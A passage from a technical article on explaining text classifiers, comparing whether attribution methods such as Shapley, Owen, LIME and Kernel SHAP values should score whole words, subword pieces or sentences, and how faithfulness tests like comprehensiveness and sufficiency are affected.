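| Danielle (two pieces) | 1.30 | 1.85 |
| Darrieus (three pieces) | 6.05 | 4.12 |

The total for each prompt stays the same apart from rounding, so the other words' scores change to offset the difference. As with Shapley values, the sum of a word's piece scores can be too high or too low. The sum for "Darrieus" is almost 50% higher than its score as a word, although three words are only an illustration and DePass divides credit by different rules.

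Hiding whole words also has a drawback, because the explanation can no longer show which part of a word mattered. For "unwatchable", a user might want to know whether the classifier relies on "un". Hong and colleagues suggest that a high score on one piece may reveal what triggers the model's memory of the whole word. In "Catalonia", the first piece, "Catal", accounts for 6.16 of the word's score of 7.43.

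### What counts as a word?

The map requires a definition of a word, and the usual definitions differ on ordinary text. A sentiment example in shapiq, a software library for Shapley values, splits the text at spaces and replaces absent words with the mask token. This works for its sentence, "I really loved this amazing film", but if the sentence ended with a full stop, the stop would be part of "film" and disappear with it. BERT's tokeniser separates punctuation from words, so a developer could also make the full stop its own feature or leave it visible in every coalition. Leaving punctuation visible keeps the sentence looking more natural, but the explanation can't show that an exclamation mark affected the prediction.

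Hyphens and apostrophes make it harder to group tokens into words. Splitting text at spaces keeps "well-made" as one feature, but BERT's tokeniser splits it at the hyphen into at least three tokens, and neither the hyphen nor the start of "made" carries the "##" prefix. A program that joins pieces by looking for "##", as Sinha and colleagues did, would therefore leave "well", the hyphen and "made" as separate features. It would also separate the "t" from the rest of "didn't", so a perturbation could hide only part of the negation.

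When a word repeats, its occurrences can be treated as separate features or as one. Suppose a review contains "dull" twice and the classifier outputs 1 if it receives at least one copy, and 0 otherwise. If the copies are separate features, each has a Shapley value of 1/2 and a leave-one-out score of 0. If they are one feature, as in LIME, "dull" scores 1 by both methods. Scoring each occurrence separately is better when the word's effect depends on its position, as in "not dull at first, but dull by the end".

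*Behind the [MASK]* (2026), a study of dementia detection from language, scores each occurrence of a word separately, then reports both the mean of the signed scores and the mean of their absolute values. A word that scores +0.3 in one place and −0.3 in another has a signed mean of 0 and an absolute mean of 0.3, so the absolute mean reflects the word's influence even when its effects cancel. But neither mean corrects for redundancy. In the example with two copies of "dull", both means are 1/2.

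Zhao and Aletras excluded Chinese from their analysis of splitting because written Chinese has no spaces between words. Hiding words in Chinese first requires running a word segmenter, and different segmenters can divide the same text differently. One may treat 北京大学 (Peking University) as a single word, while another may split it into 北京 ("Beijing") and 大学 ("university"). The arithmetic for split words applies here too, so the choice of segmenter can change the scores of the surrounding words.

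Words don't always match one to one between languages, even when both use spaces. Zaman and Belinkov added the scores of the two German words in "20 Uhr" to match them with the English "8pm". Hiding whole words removes the tokeniser's influence on the list of features, but the list then depends on where each language's spelling conventions put spaces.

### Evidence from speech

A closer comparison of combining and hiding comes from speech recognition. In *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification*, Shen, Mohebbi and colleagues (2025) tested how consistent explanations are by fine-tuning the speech model wav2vec2 nine times for each task, changing only the random seed. The tasks were to identify the intent of a spoken command (its action, object and location), the speaker, and the speaker's gender. Accuracy was at least 99% on every task, so the researchers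 assumed that the nine versions relied on similar evidence. A reliable method should then highlight the same parts of a recording for all nine.

For each of the 36 pairs of models, they calculated what share of the top-scored fifth of the features the two explanations had in common. They obtained word scores in two ways:

- They scored very short slices of the recording (10 milliseconds for the perturbation methods) and averaged the scores over each word. Agreement on the intent tasks never exceeded 0.6 with any method.
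- They used the start and end times of each word to silence whole words, and scored those directly with LIME and leave-one-out. Agreement on the intent tasks was much higher, although less so for location than for action and object.

Shen and colleagues had expected averaging to smooth out the noise. They think it failed because such a short slice has very little effect and neighbouring slices carry much the same information. The classifier that recognises "unwatchable" from any two of its three pieces has the same problem. Removing any one piece changes nothing, so all three leave-one-out scores are zero. No rule for combining those zeros can recover the word's importance, but hiding the whole word does reveal it.

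The analogy with subword tokens has limits. A spoken word that lasts half a second contains 50 slices of 10 milliseconds, whereas a written word rarely has more than a few pieces, so the effect of one piece should be easier to measure. Hiding words also gave no consistent benefit for identifying speakers or their gender, because the evidence for those is spread over the whole recording. Sentiment classification, where particular words usually matter, is closer to the intent tasks. The study measures agreement between explanations rather than faithfulness, so a method that always highlighted the first word would score perfectly.

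### Owen values: scores for pieces that add up to the word

The Owen value, which Guillermo Owen introduced in 1977, scores every piece so that the pieces' scores always add up to the word's score. Like the Shapley value, it averages each piece's marginal contributions over different orders, but it only uses orders that keep the members of each group together. For text, the groups can be words. The order un, ##able, ##watch, dull is allowed, but un, dull, ##watch, ##able is not, because "dull" separates the pieces of the word.

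The crude classifier responds to "dull" or to all three pieces of "unwatchable". In half of the orders, "dull" comes first and raises the output to 1, so the pieces add nothing. In the other half, the pieces come first, and the last one raises the output to 1. Each piece is last in a third of those orders, so it scores 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6. The word and "dull" therefore get 1/2 each, the same as when the features are whole words. Ordinary Shapley values gave each piece 1/12 and "dull" 3/4.

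In general, if the text has $g$ words and piece $i$ belongs to a word $W$ with $k$ pieces, its Owen value is

$$\sum_{R}\;\sum_{T \subseteq W \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|R|!\,(g-|R|-1)!}{g!}\cdot\frac{|T|!\,(k-|T|-1)!}{k!}\,\bigl[v(Q_R \cup T \cup \{i\}) - v(Q_R \cup T)\bigr]$$

Here $R$ runs over all subsets of the other words, and $Q_R$ contains every piece of the words in $R$. The first fraction is the Shapley weight for words, and the second is the Shapley weight for pieces within the word.

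The totals match for any classifier. In every allowed order, the pieces of $W$ enter one after another, taking the set from $Q_R$ to $Q_R \cup W$. Their contributions therefore sum to $v(Q_R \cup W) - v(Q_R)$, which is what the whole word would contribute at that point. The intermediate outputs for broken words cancel. If damaged text makes the output for "un" alone 0.1 too high, "un" gains 0.1 in that order and the next piece loses 0.1.

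So fragments can distort how a word's credit is divided among its pieces, but not the word's total or the score of any other word. None of the evidence behind the score of "dull" comes from texts with a broken "unwatchable" when we use Owen values, compared with half of it when we use ordinary Shapley values.

Owen values also need fewer runs of the model when several words are split. A text with three unsplit words and three words of three pieces each has 12 pieces and 4,096 possible coalitions. An Owen calculation uses only 640 of them, because each coalition it uses breaks up at most one word. Scoring only whole words takes 64, so Owen values are worth the extra runs only if the user wants scores for the pieces within words.

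### Does SHAP's Partition explainer keep words together?

The SHAP library's Partition explainer is an algorithm of this type. According to SHAP's documentation, it works through a hierarchy of features and gives each group the credit it would have received as a single unit. The hierarchy is a binary tree in which the whole text splits into two groups, each of those splits into two more, and so on down to single tokens.

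*shap 中 PartitionExplainer 原理解读与官方demo的调试笔记*, a blog post that traces the code of versions 0.39 and 0.40, explains the calculation. The program measures the effect of adding each half of a group twice, once with the other half hidden and once with it visible, and averages the two measurements. It then repeats this inside each half, for both situations, so the number of cases quadruples with each level of the tree. A balanced tree over 32 tokens has five levels, which gives about 4⁵ = 1,024 cases, or 32², compared with more than four billion possible coalitions.

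If the tree keeps "unwatchable" together, the word gets 1/2 in the crude example, as it should. But its pieces don't get 1/6 each, because a binary tree can't divide three pieces equally. If it joins "un" with "##watch" and then adds "##able", the recursion gives "##able" 1/4 and the other two 1/8 each, although the classifier needs all three equally. If the tree instead groups "##able" with "and dull", the word gets only 1/4 in total, all of it on "##able", and "dull" gets 3/4.

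SHAP's documentation contains no guarantee that the pieces of a word stay together. The text masker computes its own grouping of the tokens, and its reference page doesn't describe the rule. The blog post shows that the program repeatedly merges the neighbouring groups with the best score, and that the scores are meant to follow sentence structure. Pieces of a word therefore probably merge early, but the post's example has no split words. A developer who relies on word totals should inspect the tree, which the masker's `clustering` method returns, or supply a different tree.

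Even if the tree kept each word's pieces together, the totals would not equal word-level Shapley values, because the tree also groups words into phrases. Suppose a classifier needs three words, and the tree joins the first two. Those two get 1/4 each and the third gets 1/2, whereas the Shapley value gives each 1/3. SHAP's *Simple California Demo 2.0* calls the results "Binary Winter values", after an extension of the Owen value to nested groups.

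The number of pieces can also affect the scores because the program limits model runs, to 500 by default in the versions the blog post examines. It explores the groups with the largest effects first. When it reaches the limit, it divides any credit left on a group equally among the group's tokens. In the post's example, "What a great movie! if you have no taste.", the words "great" and "movie" both score 3.89, and the six tokens from "if" to the full stop all score −0.17. If the program stopped at a group made up of "unwatchable and dull", the three pieces of "unwatchable" would get three fifths of the credit because they are three of the group's five tokens. SHAP's *Partition explainer* notebook defends sharing credit within a continuous stretch of text, and notes that the effect disappears with unlimited runs.

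A newer tool in the library, the CoalitionExplainer, accepts a hierarchy that the user defines. With words as the only groups, it should produce the Owen values described above, although SHAP's demonstration applies it to tabular data, not text. In the 2026 audit, Delaunay mentions hierarchical partitions but evaluates only leave-one-out, LIME and Kernel SHAP, to establish standard baselines.

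## Does scoring words instead of pieces make explanations more or less faithful?

Hiding whole words means the classifier never sees a word with only some of its pieces hidden, and it gives readers one score per word. But word scores may not reflect the classifier's behaviour any better than piece scores do. Most tests of faithfulness assume that if an explanation has found the features a model relies on, removing them should change the output a lot.

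### Measures based on removal

DeYoung and colleagues introduced the two most common measures in 2020 with ERASER, a benchmark for explanations of text models. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of the class the model predicted for text $x$, and let $R_k$ be the $k$ features with the highest scores. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness}_k = p(x) - p(x \setminus R_k), \qquad \text{sufficiency}_k = p(x) - p(R_k)$$

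Higher is better for comprehensiveness. Sufficiency is the drop when only the top features remain, so lower is better.

In the running example, suppose hiding the four plainer words makes no difference. For $k = 1$, an explanation that ranks "unwatchable" first has a comprehensiveness of 0.96 − 0.81 = 0.15 and a sufficiency of 0.96 − 0.90 = 0.06. For an explanation that ranks "dull" first, the two numbers swap, so it is worse on both measures.

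Researchers average over several values of $k$ to avoid depending on one. ERASER uses the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of features. *ferret* (Attanasio, Pastor and colleagues, 2022), a software library for comparing explanations of transformers, uses the top 10% to 100% in steps of 10% and leaves out features with negative scores. Averages from different papers are therefore rarely comparable.

A *deletion curve* removes the features one at a time, from the highest-scored to the lowest, and records the probability after each step. The area under it is roughly the average height:

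$$\text{deletion area} \approx \frac{1}{M+1}\sum_{k=0}^{M} p(x \setminus R_k)$$

A lower area under the deletion curve is better, because the probability should fall early. An insertion curve starts from an empty text and adds the features in the same order, so a higher area is better.

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that comprehensiveness and sufficiency can rank the same two explanations in opposite order. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a model gives "The film was not good and rather dull" a 0.95 probability of being negative. Removing "not" lowers this to 0.50, and keeping only "not" gives 0.55. Removing "dull" lowers it to 0.85, and keeping only "dull" gives 0.80. Comprehensiveness favours the explanation that ranks "not" first, because removing that word lowers the probability more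 (by 0.45 against 0.10). Sufficiency favours the one that ranks "dull" first, because keeping only that word lowers the probability less (by 0.15 against 0.40).

### An audit that compares the two units

Delaunay's audit of November 2026 directly compares scoring words with scoring pieces. It tests Tev1-0.8B, a model with 0.8 billion parameters, on two tasks. In e-SNLI, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the other task, it judges how urgently the patient in a synthetic emergency-room note needs care. Each task has a three-way version, called Choice, and a yes/no version.

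Delaunay explained 100 inputs with leave-one-out, LIME, Kernel SHAP and a version of Kernel SHAP that works with log-odds, and added random rankings as a control. Kernel SHAP used up to 512 coalitions per input. Hidden features were deleted, first as words and then as pieces from the model's own tokeniser. The table gives the average comprehensiveness for three of the rankings:

| Task | Kernel SHAP: words, pieces | LIME: words, pieces | Random: words, pieces |
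|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI, three-way | 0.658, 0.662 | 0.663, 0.668 | 0.195, 0.226 |
| e-SNLI, yes/no | 0.563, 0.554 | 0.569, 0.556 | 0.156, 0.180 |
| Triage, three-way | 0.453, 0.469 | 0.464, 0.459 | 0.056, 0.101 |
| Triage, yes/no | 0.422, 0.437 | 0.455, 0.450 | 0.052, 0.076 |

Delaunay concludes that scoring words instead of pieces loses no faithfulness, because the results for the two units are within 0.03 of each other. For comprehensiveness, the largest difference across all four real methods is 0.020, and neither unit is consistently better. Two differences in sufficiency are slightly larger than 0.03 (0.037 for LIME on three-way triage and 0.036 for leave-one-out on yes/no triage), and words do better in both cases.

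But random rankings also score higher with pieces in all four settings, and compared with chance, word scores did slightly better than piece scores. On three-way e-SNLI, Kernel SHAP's margin over chance is 0.658 − 0.195 = 0.463 with words and 0.662 − 0.226 = 0.436 with pieces. In the other three settings, the margin falls from 0.407 with words to 0.374 with pieces, from 0.397 to 0.368 and from 0.370 to 0.361. Kernel SHAP's margins on sufficiency and on the deletion and insertion curves are also smaller with pieces.

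### Why random rankings improve with pieces

The running example suggests one reason why random rankings improved in the audit while good ones barely changed. Suppose again that the classifier ignores "unwatchable" unless it is complete, so that deleting any of its pieces does as much damage as deleting the whole word. A random deletion hits "unwatchable" one time in six with words, but three times in eight with pieces. Counting "dull" as well, one random deletion lowers the probability by an average of 0.035 with words and 0.064 with pieces. An explanation that already ranks "unwatchable" first gains nothing from the split, because the drop is 0.15 either way.

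The same percentage of pieces and of words can also cover different amounts of text. Half of the running example is three words or four pieces. Removing the top four pieces removes only two words if the pieces are un, ##watch, ##able and dull, but it affects four words if each piece comes from a different word.

Rounding adds to the mismatch. Delaunay rounds each percentage up to a whole number of features and drops duplicate counts. For a text of 20 words, the test removes 1, 2, 4 and 10 words, an average of 21% of the words. If the tokeniser splits the same text into 26 pieces, the test removes 1, 2, 3, 6 and 13 pieces, an average of 19%.

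*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) deals with a similar problem by removing the same number of unique tokens for every type of explanation. If the top three words contain five pieces, the test of a piece-level explanation would also have to remove five pieces. The problem also arises with images. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast scans, lists the granularity of the removed regions among the choices that affect such tests.

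The margin over chance is also an imperfect measure, because the more random deletions lower the probability, the less room an explanation has to do better. Comprehensiveness cannot exceed 1, so one correction is to divide the margin by the distance from the random score to 1. This removes most of the apparent advantage of words. On three-way e-SNLI, Kernel SHAP covers 57.5% of that distance with words and 56.3% with pieces. On yes/no triage, it covers 39.0% with words and 39.1% with pieces.

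Sampling error could explain some of what remains, because the same 512 coalitions have to cover more features when the features are pieces. When Delaunay doubled the number of coalitions to 1,024 in a check on ten inputs, 16% of the features in Kernel SHAP's top fifth changed on the three-way questions. The tables comparing the units have no confidence intervals, so differences of 0.01 or 0.02 may be noise.

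The audit therefore gives no sign that scoring words makes explanations less faithful, and only a weak hint that it helps. This may not hold for every model, since Tev1-0.8B is small, reads from left to right, and received only English text. If the tokeniser split few words, scoring words and scoring pieces would give similar results no matter how badly fragments distort explanations. What counts as a word is also debatable. In one triage note, the word-level explanation scores the "68" and the "40" of a blood-pressure reading separately.

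### Deletion or a placeholder

Delaunay also repeated the tests with removed words replaced by the word MASK in square brackets. The choice of removal method made a much larger difference to comprehensiveness than the choice of unit:

| Task (word scores) | Kernel SHAP: deletion, placeholder | Random: deletion, placeholder |
|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI, three-way | 0.658, 0.584 | 0.195, 0.297 |
| e-SNLI, yes/no | 0.563, 0.466 | 0.156, 0.234 |
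| Triage, three-way | 0.453, 0.426 | 0.056, 0.111 |
| Triage, yes/no | 0.422, 0.341 | 0.052, 0.086 |

Delaunay says the lower scores for real explanations confirm that the placeholder is an out-of-distribution input for this model. The random column is better evidence, because replacing a random word with the placeholder does up to twice as much damage as deleting it. The word is gone either way, so the placeholder itself must disturb the model. On three-way e-SNLI, switching from deletion to replacement lowers Kernel SHAP's margin over chance from 0.463 to 0.287, while switching from words to pieces lowers it by 0.027.

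Tev1-0.8B is built on Qwen3.5, which did not learn the MASK token in pre-training. BERT did, so this problem is not a reason to avoid using MASK with BERT. Basu and Chakraborty found a similar problem with GPT-2, another left-to-right model. On short film reviews, the top-scored tokens beat random ones in 59.8% of comparisons when the test deleted the rest of the text, but in only 12.9% when it replaced the rest with the unknown token.

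Their results also show how much the removal method can change the result. For Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, attention-based explanations beat random ones 86.4% of the time when tokens were deleted, but only 42.6% of the time, worse than chance, when tokens from other texts replaced the removed ones. Both results would be hard to interpret without a random control, because removing almost anything lowers the output. In one of their tests on reasoning steps, an explanation had a comprehensiveness of 0.95 but beat random selections only 19% of the time.

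### When the test resembles the method

Delaunay does not say whether the explanations were recomputed with placeholders for the placeholder tests. If the explanations were computed by deletion, Pham and colleagues would predict some of the drop in scores, because in their experiments each removal method did best on the test that removed words the same way.

Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, show a stronger form of this circularity. One common test removes each feature separately and checks whether the sizes of the effects match the explanation's ranking. Leave-one-out scores are those effects, so they match perfectly and no other method can beat them.

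No explanation is known in advance to score best on comprehensiveness and sufficiency, but a program can search for one. Zhou and Shah's program searched for the word ranking with the highest comprehensiveness minus sufficiency, adding one word at a time and keeping the 100 most promising partial rankings at each step. For a RoBERTa classifier of film reviews, the resulting explanations had an average comprehensiveness of 0.740, compared with 0.682 for LIME, 0.612 for SHAP, 0.509 for leave-one-out and 0.218 for random scores.

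If comprehensiveness measured the quality of an explanation, there would be little reason to use any method other than the search. Zhou and Shah largely accept this. They had worried that the search would exploit quirks of the measure, but its explanations also did well on other measures and on tests with known answers. Conversely, they point out that anyone can invent a measure to favour a particular method, such as closeness to that method's own scores.

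*Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (2024) argues that removal tests mostly measure how similar an explanation method is to the test, which may favour LIME. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes an even plainer case, in which some researchers test whether scores add up to the change in output, and methods built to guarantee this pass automatically. Exact Shapley values for words and for pieces both pass, even when the word values give "unwatchable" 1/2 and the piece values give it 1/4.

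The same circularity affects the comparison of units. Delaunay tested word scores by removing words and piece scores by removing pieces. The similar results show that each set of scores is about equally good at predicting the damage from its own kind of removal, but not whether adding up piece scores would identify the words that matter most. A more direct test would add up the piece scores for each word, rank the words under both explanations, and delete the same number of top-ranked words for each. This test would still favor word scores, because it removes whole words.

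There may be no neutral choice between scoring words and scoring pieces. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines faithfulness relative to a particular set of changes to the input, and requires that the model saw such changes in training. By the first part of that definition, piece scores can be faithful to the effects of removing pieces without being faithful to the effects of removing words. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the test should depend on what the explanation claims and what people use it for. If an explanation identifies which words mattered, that is a reason to test it by removing words.

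Choosing in advance which words should determine the model's answer avoids the circularity. Delaunay instructed models to classify a routine medical note as an emergency if it contained a code word such as "velvet", and then checked whether the explanations found the code word. In 28 cases where any one of three code words was enough, Kernel SHAP always ranked all three at the top. On average, code words made up 64% of leave-one-out's top three words and 57% of LIME's. These figures include only cases where the model obeyed the rule, and the explanations scored whole words. Using code words that the tokeniser splits into several pieces would allow a direct comparison between scoring words and scoring pieces.

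### Agreement with human highlights

Another common test compares the top-scored features with words that people marked as important. In e-SNLI, three annotators highlighted the words that justified each answer, and Delaunay counted a word as important if at least two of them chose it. On three-way questions that the model answered correctly, 59.1% of leave-one-out's top words were important by this definition, compared with 57.5% for LIME, 56.5% for Kernel SHAP and 21.6% for random rankings. Leave-one-out scored highest on this test, although it had the lowest comprehensiveness of the methods, excluding random rankings.

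Agreement with people is usually called *plausibility*, which is different from faithfulness. A classifier may rely on words that no person would choose, and a faithful explanation should reveal them. Basu and Chakraborty compared the two properties for three models on e-SNLI and found correlations below 0.04 in absolute value. With about 400 examples per model, they could have missed a weak correlation but probably not one above 0.14.

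Delaunay reports agreement with highlights only for word scores. Making the same comparison for piece scores requires transferring the highlights from words to pieces. In ferret, Attanasio and colleagues mark every piece of a highlighted word as relevant, which gives extra weight to words with many pieces.

Suppose people highlight "unwatchable" and "dull", and one explanation selects only "unwatchable" while another selects only "dull". If we count words, both explanations have perfect precision and find half of the highlights, so each has an F1 of 0.67. If we count pieces, "unwatchable" counts as three and "dull" as one. The first explanation then finds three of the four highlighted pieces, for an F1 of 0.86, and the second finds one, for an F1 of 0.40.

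*Learning to Explain* uses the same transfer for training. In its evaluation, it gives each word the score of its highest-scored piece, which is meant to make the result independent of how the tokeniser splits words. This stops long words from counting several times, but a word with more pieces still has more chances of a high score. If every piece gets a random score between 0 and 1, an unsplit word averages 0.5 and a word in three pieces averages 0.75. Rare words are usually split into more pieces, so when people tend to highlight rare words, even a random explanation would agree with them more often than it should.

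### Different methods, different words

Changing the method can alter an explanation of a prediction far more than switching between words and pieces did in Delaunay's audit. Attanasio and colleagues explain a multilingual sentiment model's prediction that "Great movie for a great nap!" is positive, with a probability of 0.92. SHAP's Partition explainer gives each "great" a score of +0.35, whereas LIME gives them −0.07 and −0.24. Comprehensiveness is 0.41 for Partition SHAP and 0.01 for LIME, which suggests that LIME's scores are wrong. Circularity doesn't easily explain this result, since both methods hide parts of the text.

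Perturbation methods can also disagree with gradient methods. *Behind the [MASK]* (Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde, August 2026), a dementia study, compared Partition SHAP with integrated gradients, which adds up the model's sensitivity to each token along a path from a blank input to the real one. The study used both methods to explain a BERT model's predictions for 48 transcripts of people describing a picture, then averaged each token's scores. Of the 20 tokens with the most extreme average scores under integrated gradients, only 11 had the same sign under Partition SHAP, about as many as expected by chance. The rank correlation was 0.362.

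Some of the disagreement may come from differences in set-up. The integrated-gradients scores are averages over five training runs of the model, while the Partition SHAP scores come from only one run, with a limit of 500 model evaluations per transcript. Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde did not run deletion or insertion tests on the Partition SHAP scores, so we can't tell from their study which method is closer to the model's behaviour. Partition SHAP's highest-scored tokens also included the fragments "ing" and "tin". An average score for "ing" can combine its effects in many unrelated words, so we learn little from it about any one word.

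## Which units suit long prompts and generated answers?

Even if word scores and piece scores are equally faithful, piece scores take more computation. Each additional feature doubles the number of coalitions, so a text of 12 words has 4,096 coalitions, while the same text split into 17 pieces by the tokeniser has 131,072.

Sampling limits this growth. At a thousand samples per feature, IME needs 24,000 model runs for the 12 words and 34,000 for the 17 pieces, which is 42% more rather than 32 times as many. But IME's typical error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so halving it takes four times as many runs.

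Delaunay checked how much Kernel SHAP's rankings depend on the sample of coalitions, using ten inputs and a reference ranking from 1,024 coalitions. On three-way questions, the rank correlation with the reference was 0.67 for 128 coalitions, 0.79 for 256 and 0.84 for 512. The reference is also an estimate, so these correlations measure how much the ranking still changes as coalitions are added, not how close it is to the exact ranking.

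Each run takes longer if the model writes text. Delaunay reports that an explanation with 512 coalitions takes 1.3 to 3.2 seconds on the fastest models in the audit, which return probabilities in a single pass. Google's Gemma4-8B takes about 15 seconds if it produces only one token, and 4 to 41 minutes if it writes a structured answer or its reasoning.

These times aren't quite comparable. The shortest rely on four parallel workers and reusing stored results, and they seem too low, since the fastest model peaked at 40 requests per second. The 41-minute figure is for 512 answers generated one after another at Gemma's median of 4.9 seconds each. Generated the same way, 512 one-token answers from Gemma would take 38 seconds, so writing out the reasoning makes an explanation about 65 times slower. Model size also matters. Clef-27B, the largest single-pass model in the audit, handles 0.6 requests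 per second and would need 14 minutes for 512.

### Sentences as features

Larger units reduce the number of features and may also damage the text less. Rychener, Renard and colleagues made both arguments against using words as features for BERT in *Sentence-Based Model Agnostic NLP Interpretability* (2020). Passages in SQuAD 2.0, a question-answering data set, average 137.7 words but only 5.1 sentences. Five sentences have 32 coalitions, few enough to run the model on every one.

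One experiment measured the damage by removing either one random sentence or the same number of random words from each of 10,000 Wikipedia passages, then comparing BERT's final vectors for the CLS token with those for the intact passages. The Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one set of points has to move to match another, was 8.6 after removing words and 4.1 after removing sentences.

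In a second experiment, they trained a classifier to recognise altered passages from these vectors. It was much better at detecting five missing words than one missing sentence, even though a sentence averages 27 words. With every model they tried except RoBERTa, it did little better than guessing when a sentence was missing.

Neither experiment shows that a model gives wrong answers for the altered passages. Both removed only one sentence at a time, whereas Kernel SHAP with sentences as features would also run the model on passages with only one sentence left. GUTEK, the method Rychener and colleagues propose, avoids such extremes by removing as few sentences as possible and fitting an unweighted linear regression to the results.

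On a benchmark where the sentence that should matter is known in advance, GUTEK scored 88.6 out of 100 for finding that sentence with ten model runs per text. LIME, with its word scores added up by sentence, scored 37.7 with ten runs and 58.0 with 100. LIME could hardly do well with ten runs, because they can't determine more than a hundred coefficients. The test also suits methods that score sentences, because the correct answer is a sentence. The 2026 work on energy-based surrogates still takes this approach, adapting LIME to whole sentences.

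Zafar and colleagues describe two ways to get a sentence score from SHAP. One adds up the scores of the sentence's tokens, which they justify by assuming that features are independent. The other hides the whole sentence. The arithmetic is the same as for words and pieces, so the two results can differ when tokens interact across sentences.

Their experiments compared sentences with tokens on film reviews, medical abstracts and Wikipedia articles. SHAP's sentence scores varied less between runs on the same input than its token scores did. Sentence explanations also agreed more closely between two BERT models that differed only in their random starting weights, and differed more between a trained model and one with randomised weights, as they should.

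For almost half of the film reviews, the top quarter of the sentences for the trained model had nothing in common with the top quarter for the randomised one. This is weaker evidence for the last result than it looks, because the lack of overlap is partly due to having few sentences to choose from. In a review of eight sentences, two random pairs have no sentence in common 54% of the time, whereas two random selections of 50 from 200 tokens almost always overlap.

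Zafar and colleagues also asked people to label texts with either words or sentences highlighted, each covering about a tenth of the tokens. People who saw highlighted sentences labelled the texts more accurately and took about as long or less. This is good evidence that sentences are easier to use, but it doesn't show that sentence scores are more faithful to the model.

Phrases are a compromise between words and sentences. GrammarSHAP, a 2022 method, uses a constituency parse to divide a sentence into nested phrases and gives scores at several levels. In the running example, "unwatchable and dull" could be scored as one unit, with its words scored individually at a lower level. The smallest units in the parse are whole words, so no phrase splits a word.

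### A decisive word in a long sentence

A sentence's score is the net effect of its words, so strong effects in opposite directions can cancel out. Suppose a review contains the sentence "The film was unwatchable, but the costumes were lovely." If "unwatchable" raises the probability of a negative review by 0.30, "lovely" lowers it by 0.25 and the words don't interact, the sentence scores 0.05. It would rank below "I left early", which scores 0.08, even though it contains the most influential word in the review.

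Even when a sentence scores high, readers may credit the wrong part of it. In Delaunay's tests with a single code word, removing that word from a routine medical note lowered the probability of "emergency" from about 0.98 to below 0.01. Leave-one-out, LIME and Kernel SHAP all ranked the code word first every time. A sentence-level explanation could show only that the sentence containing the code word mattered, and a reader would probably credit the sentence's medical content.

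### Choosing what to explain in a generated answer

Models such as GPT-2 and Llama generate text one token at a time, from left to right. Attribution methods explain a number, so a generated answer must first be represented by one. The probability of the next token is the most obvious one to use, but that token may be only the first piece of a word.

Suppose a model continues "The critic hated the film and called it" with "unwatchable", written as the tokens "un", "watch" and "able". Assume that "able" is certain once the model has written "unwatch".

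| Prompt | "un" | "watch" after "un" | Whole word |
|---|---|---|---|
| complete | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.300 |
| without "hated" | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.120 |
| without "film" | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.054 |

If the explanation targets the first piece, the leave-one-out scores are 0.30 for "hated" and 0.06 for "film". If it targets the whole word, they are 0.18 and 0.246, so "film" matters more. "Hated" makes some negative word likely, but without "film" that word could just as well be "unfair" or "unbearable".

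When scores explain log probabilities, the scores for the pieces of an output word add up to the score for the whole word, because the word's log probability is the sum of the log probabilities of its pieces. This requires every run to continue from the same earlier pieces of the answer. For example, hiding "film" lowers the log probability of "un" by 0.11 and that of "watch" by 1.61, which adds up to 1.72 for the word. By the additivity axiom, the same holds for Shapley values. Split words are therefore easier to handle in the output than in the input.

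Some commercial services return text without probabilities. The explainer can then run the model on the full and perturbed prompts and use the similarity between the two answers as $v(S)$.

Many generative models were not trained with a MASK token, so explanation methods often delete text instead of masking it. One method in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* hides sentences by replacing them with end-of-sequence tokens, which normally mark the end of a text.

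### TokenSHAP compares whole answers

*TokenSHAP* (Horovicz and Goldshmidt, 2024) explains a model's answer by comparing it with the answers to shortened prompts. The method deletes some of the prompt's features, which can be tokens or longer strings, then joins the rest into a new prompt and has the model answer it. It represents the original and new answers by their word counts, with more weight on rare words (TF-IDF), and calculates their cosine similarity.

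This similarity target depends more on the answer's wording than on its meaning. Replacing "awful" with "dreadful" lowers the similarity, while adding "not" to a long answer hardly changes it. If the features are subword pieces, removing some and joining the rest can also create new words.

TokenSHAP always runs the prompts with exactly one feature missing and can add a random sample of others. The score of a feature is a difference between two averages:

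$$\phi_i = \text{mean of } v(S) \text{ with } i \in S \;-\; \text{mean of } v(S) \text{ with } i \notin S$$

Horovicz and Goldshmidt call the result a Shapley value, but this formula gives the Banzhaf value if the averages run over all coalitions, which has the problems for split words described earlier. If TokenSHAP runs only the prompts with one feature missing, it gives the same ranking as leave-one-out.

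In their main test, Horovicz and Goldshmidt inserted random words into prompts and checked whether these words scored lower than the original ones. The average gap was 0.033 for TokenSHAP, 0.019 when they had a language model rate the words, and 0.017 for random scores. Random scores should show no gap, so about half of TokenSHAP's gap could be noise or a flaw in the set-up. They didn't include LIME or Kernel SHAP in this test. They acknowledge that TokenSHAP requires a lot of computation and that its scores vary between runs.

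### SyntaxShap follows the grammar of the prompt

*SyntaxShap* (Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2024) uses a dependency tree to reduce the number of coalitions. In this tree, every word except the top one is attached to a word that it modifies or completes. The top word is usually the main verb, with its subject and object one level down and their modifiers below them.

An allowed coalition contains every word above some level, any selection of the words on that level, and nothing below it. A word's score is its average contribution when it joins the allowed coalitions from its own level or higher. Scoring a 12-word sentence with 1, 4, 4 and 3 words on its four levels takes 200 different texts instead of 4,096. The restriction breaks the efficiency axiom, so the scores no longer add up to the change in the output.

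SyntaxShap explains only the next token. To test it, Amara and colleagues kept the top-scored half of the words in each prompt and added up the drop in probability for the model's ten most likely next tokens. Lower is better. The results for a data set of general statements were:

| Method | GPT-2 | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.578 | 0.687 |
| LIME | 0.579 | 0.686 |
| Partition SHAP | 0.550 | 0.687 |
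| Shapley values from all coalitions | 0.518 | too slow for long sentences |
| SyntaxShap | 0.512 | 0.615 |

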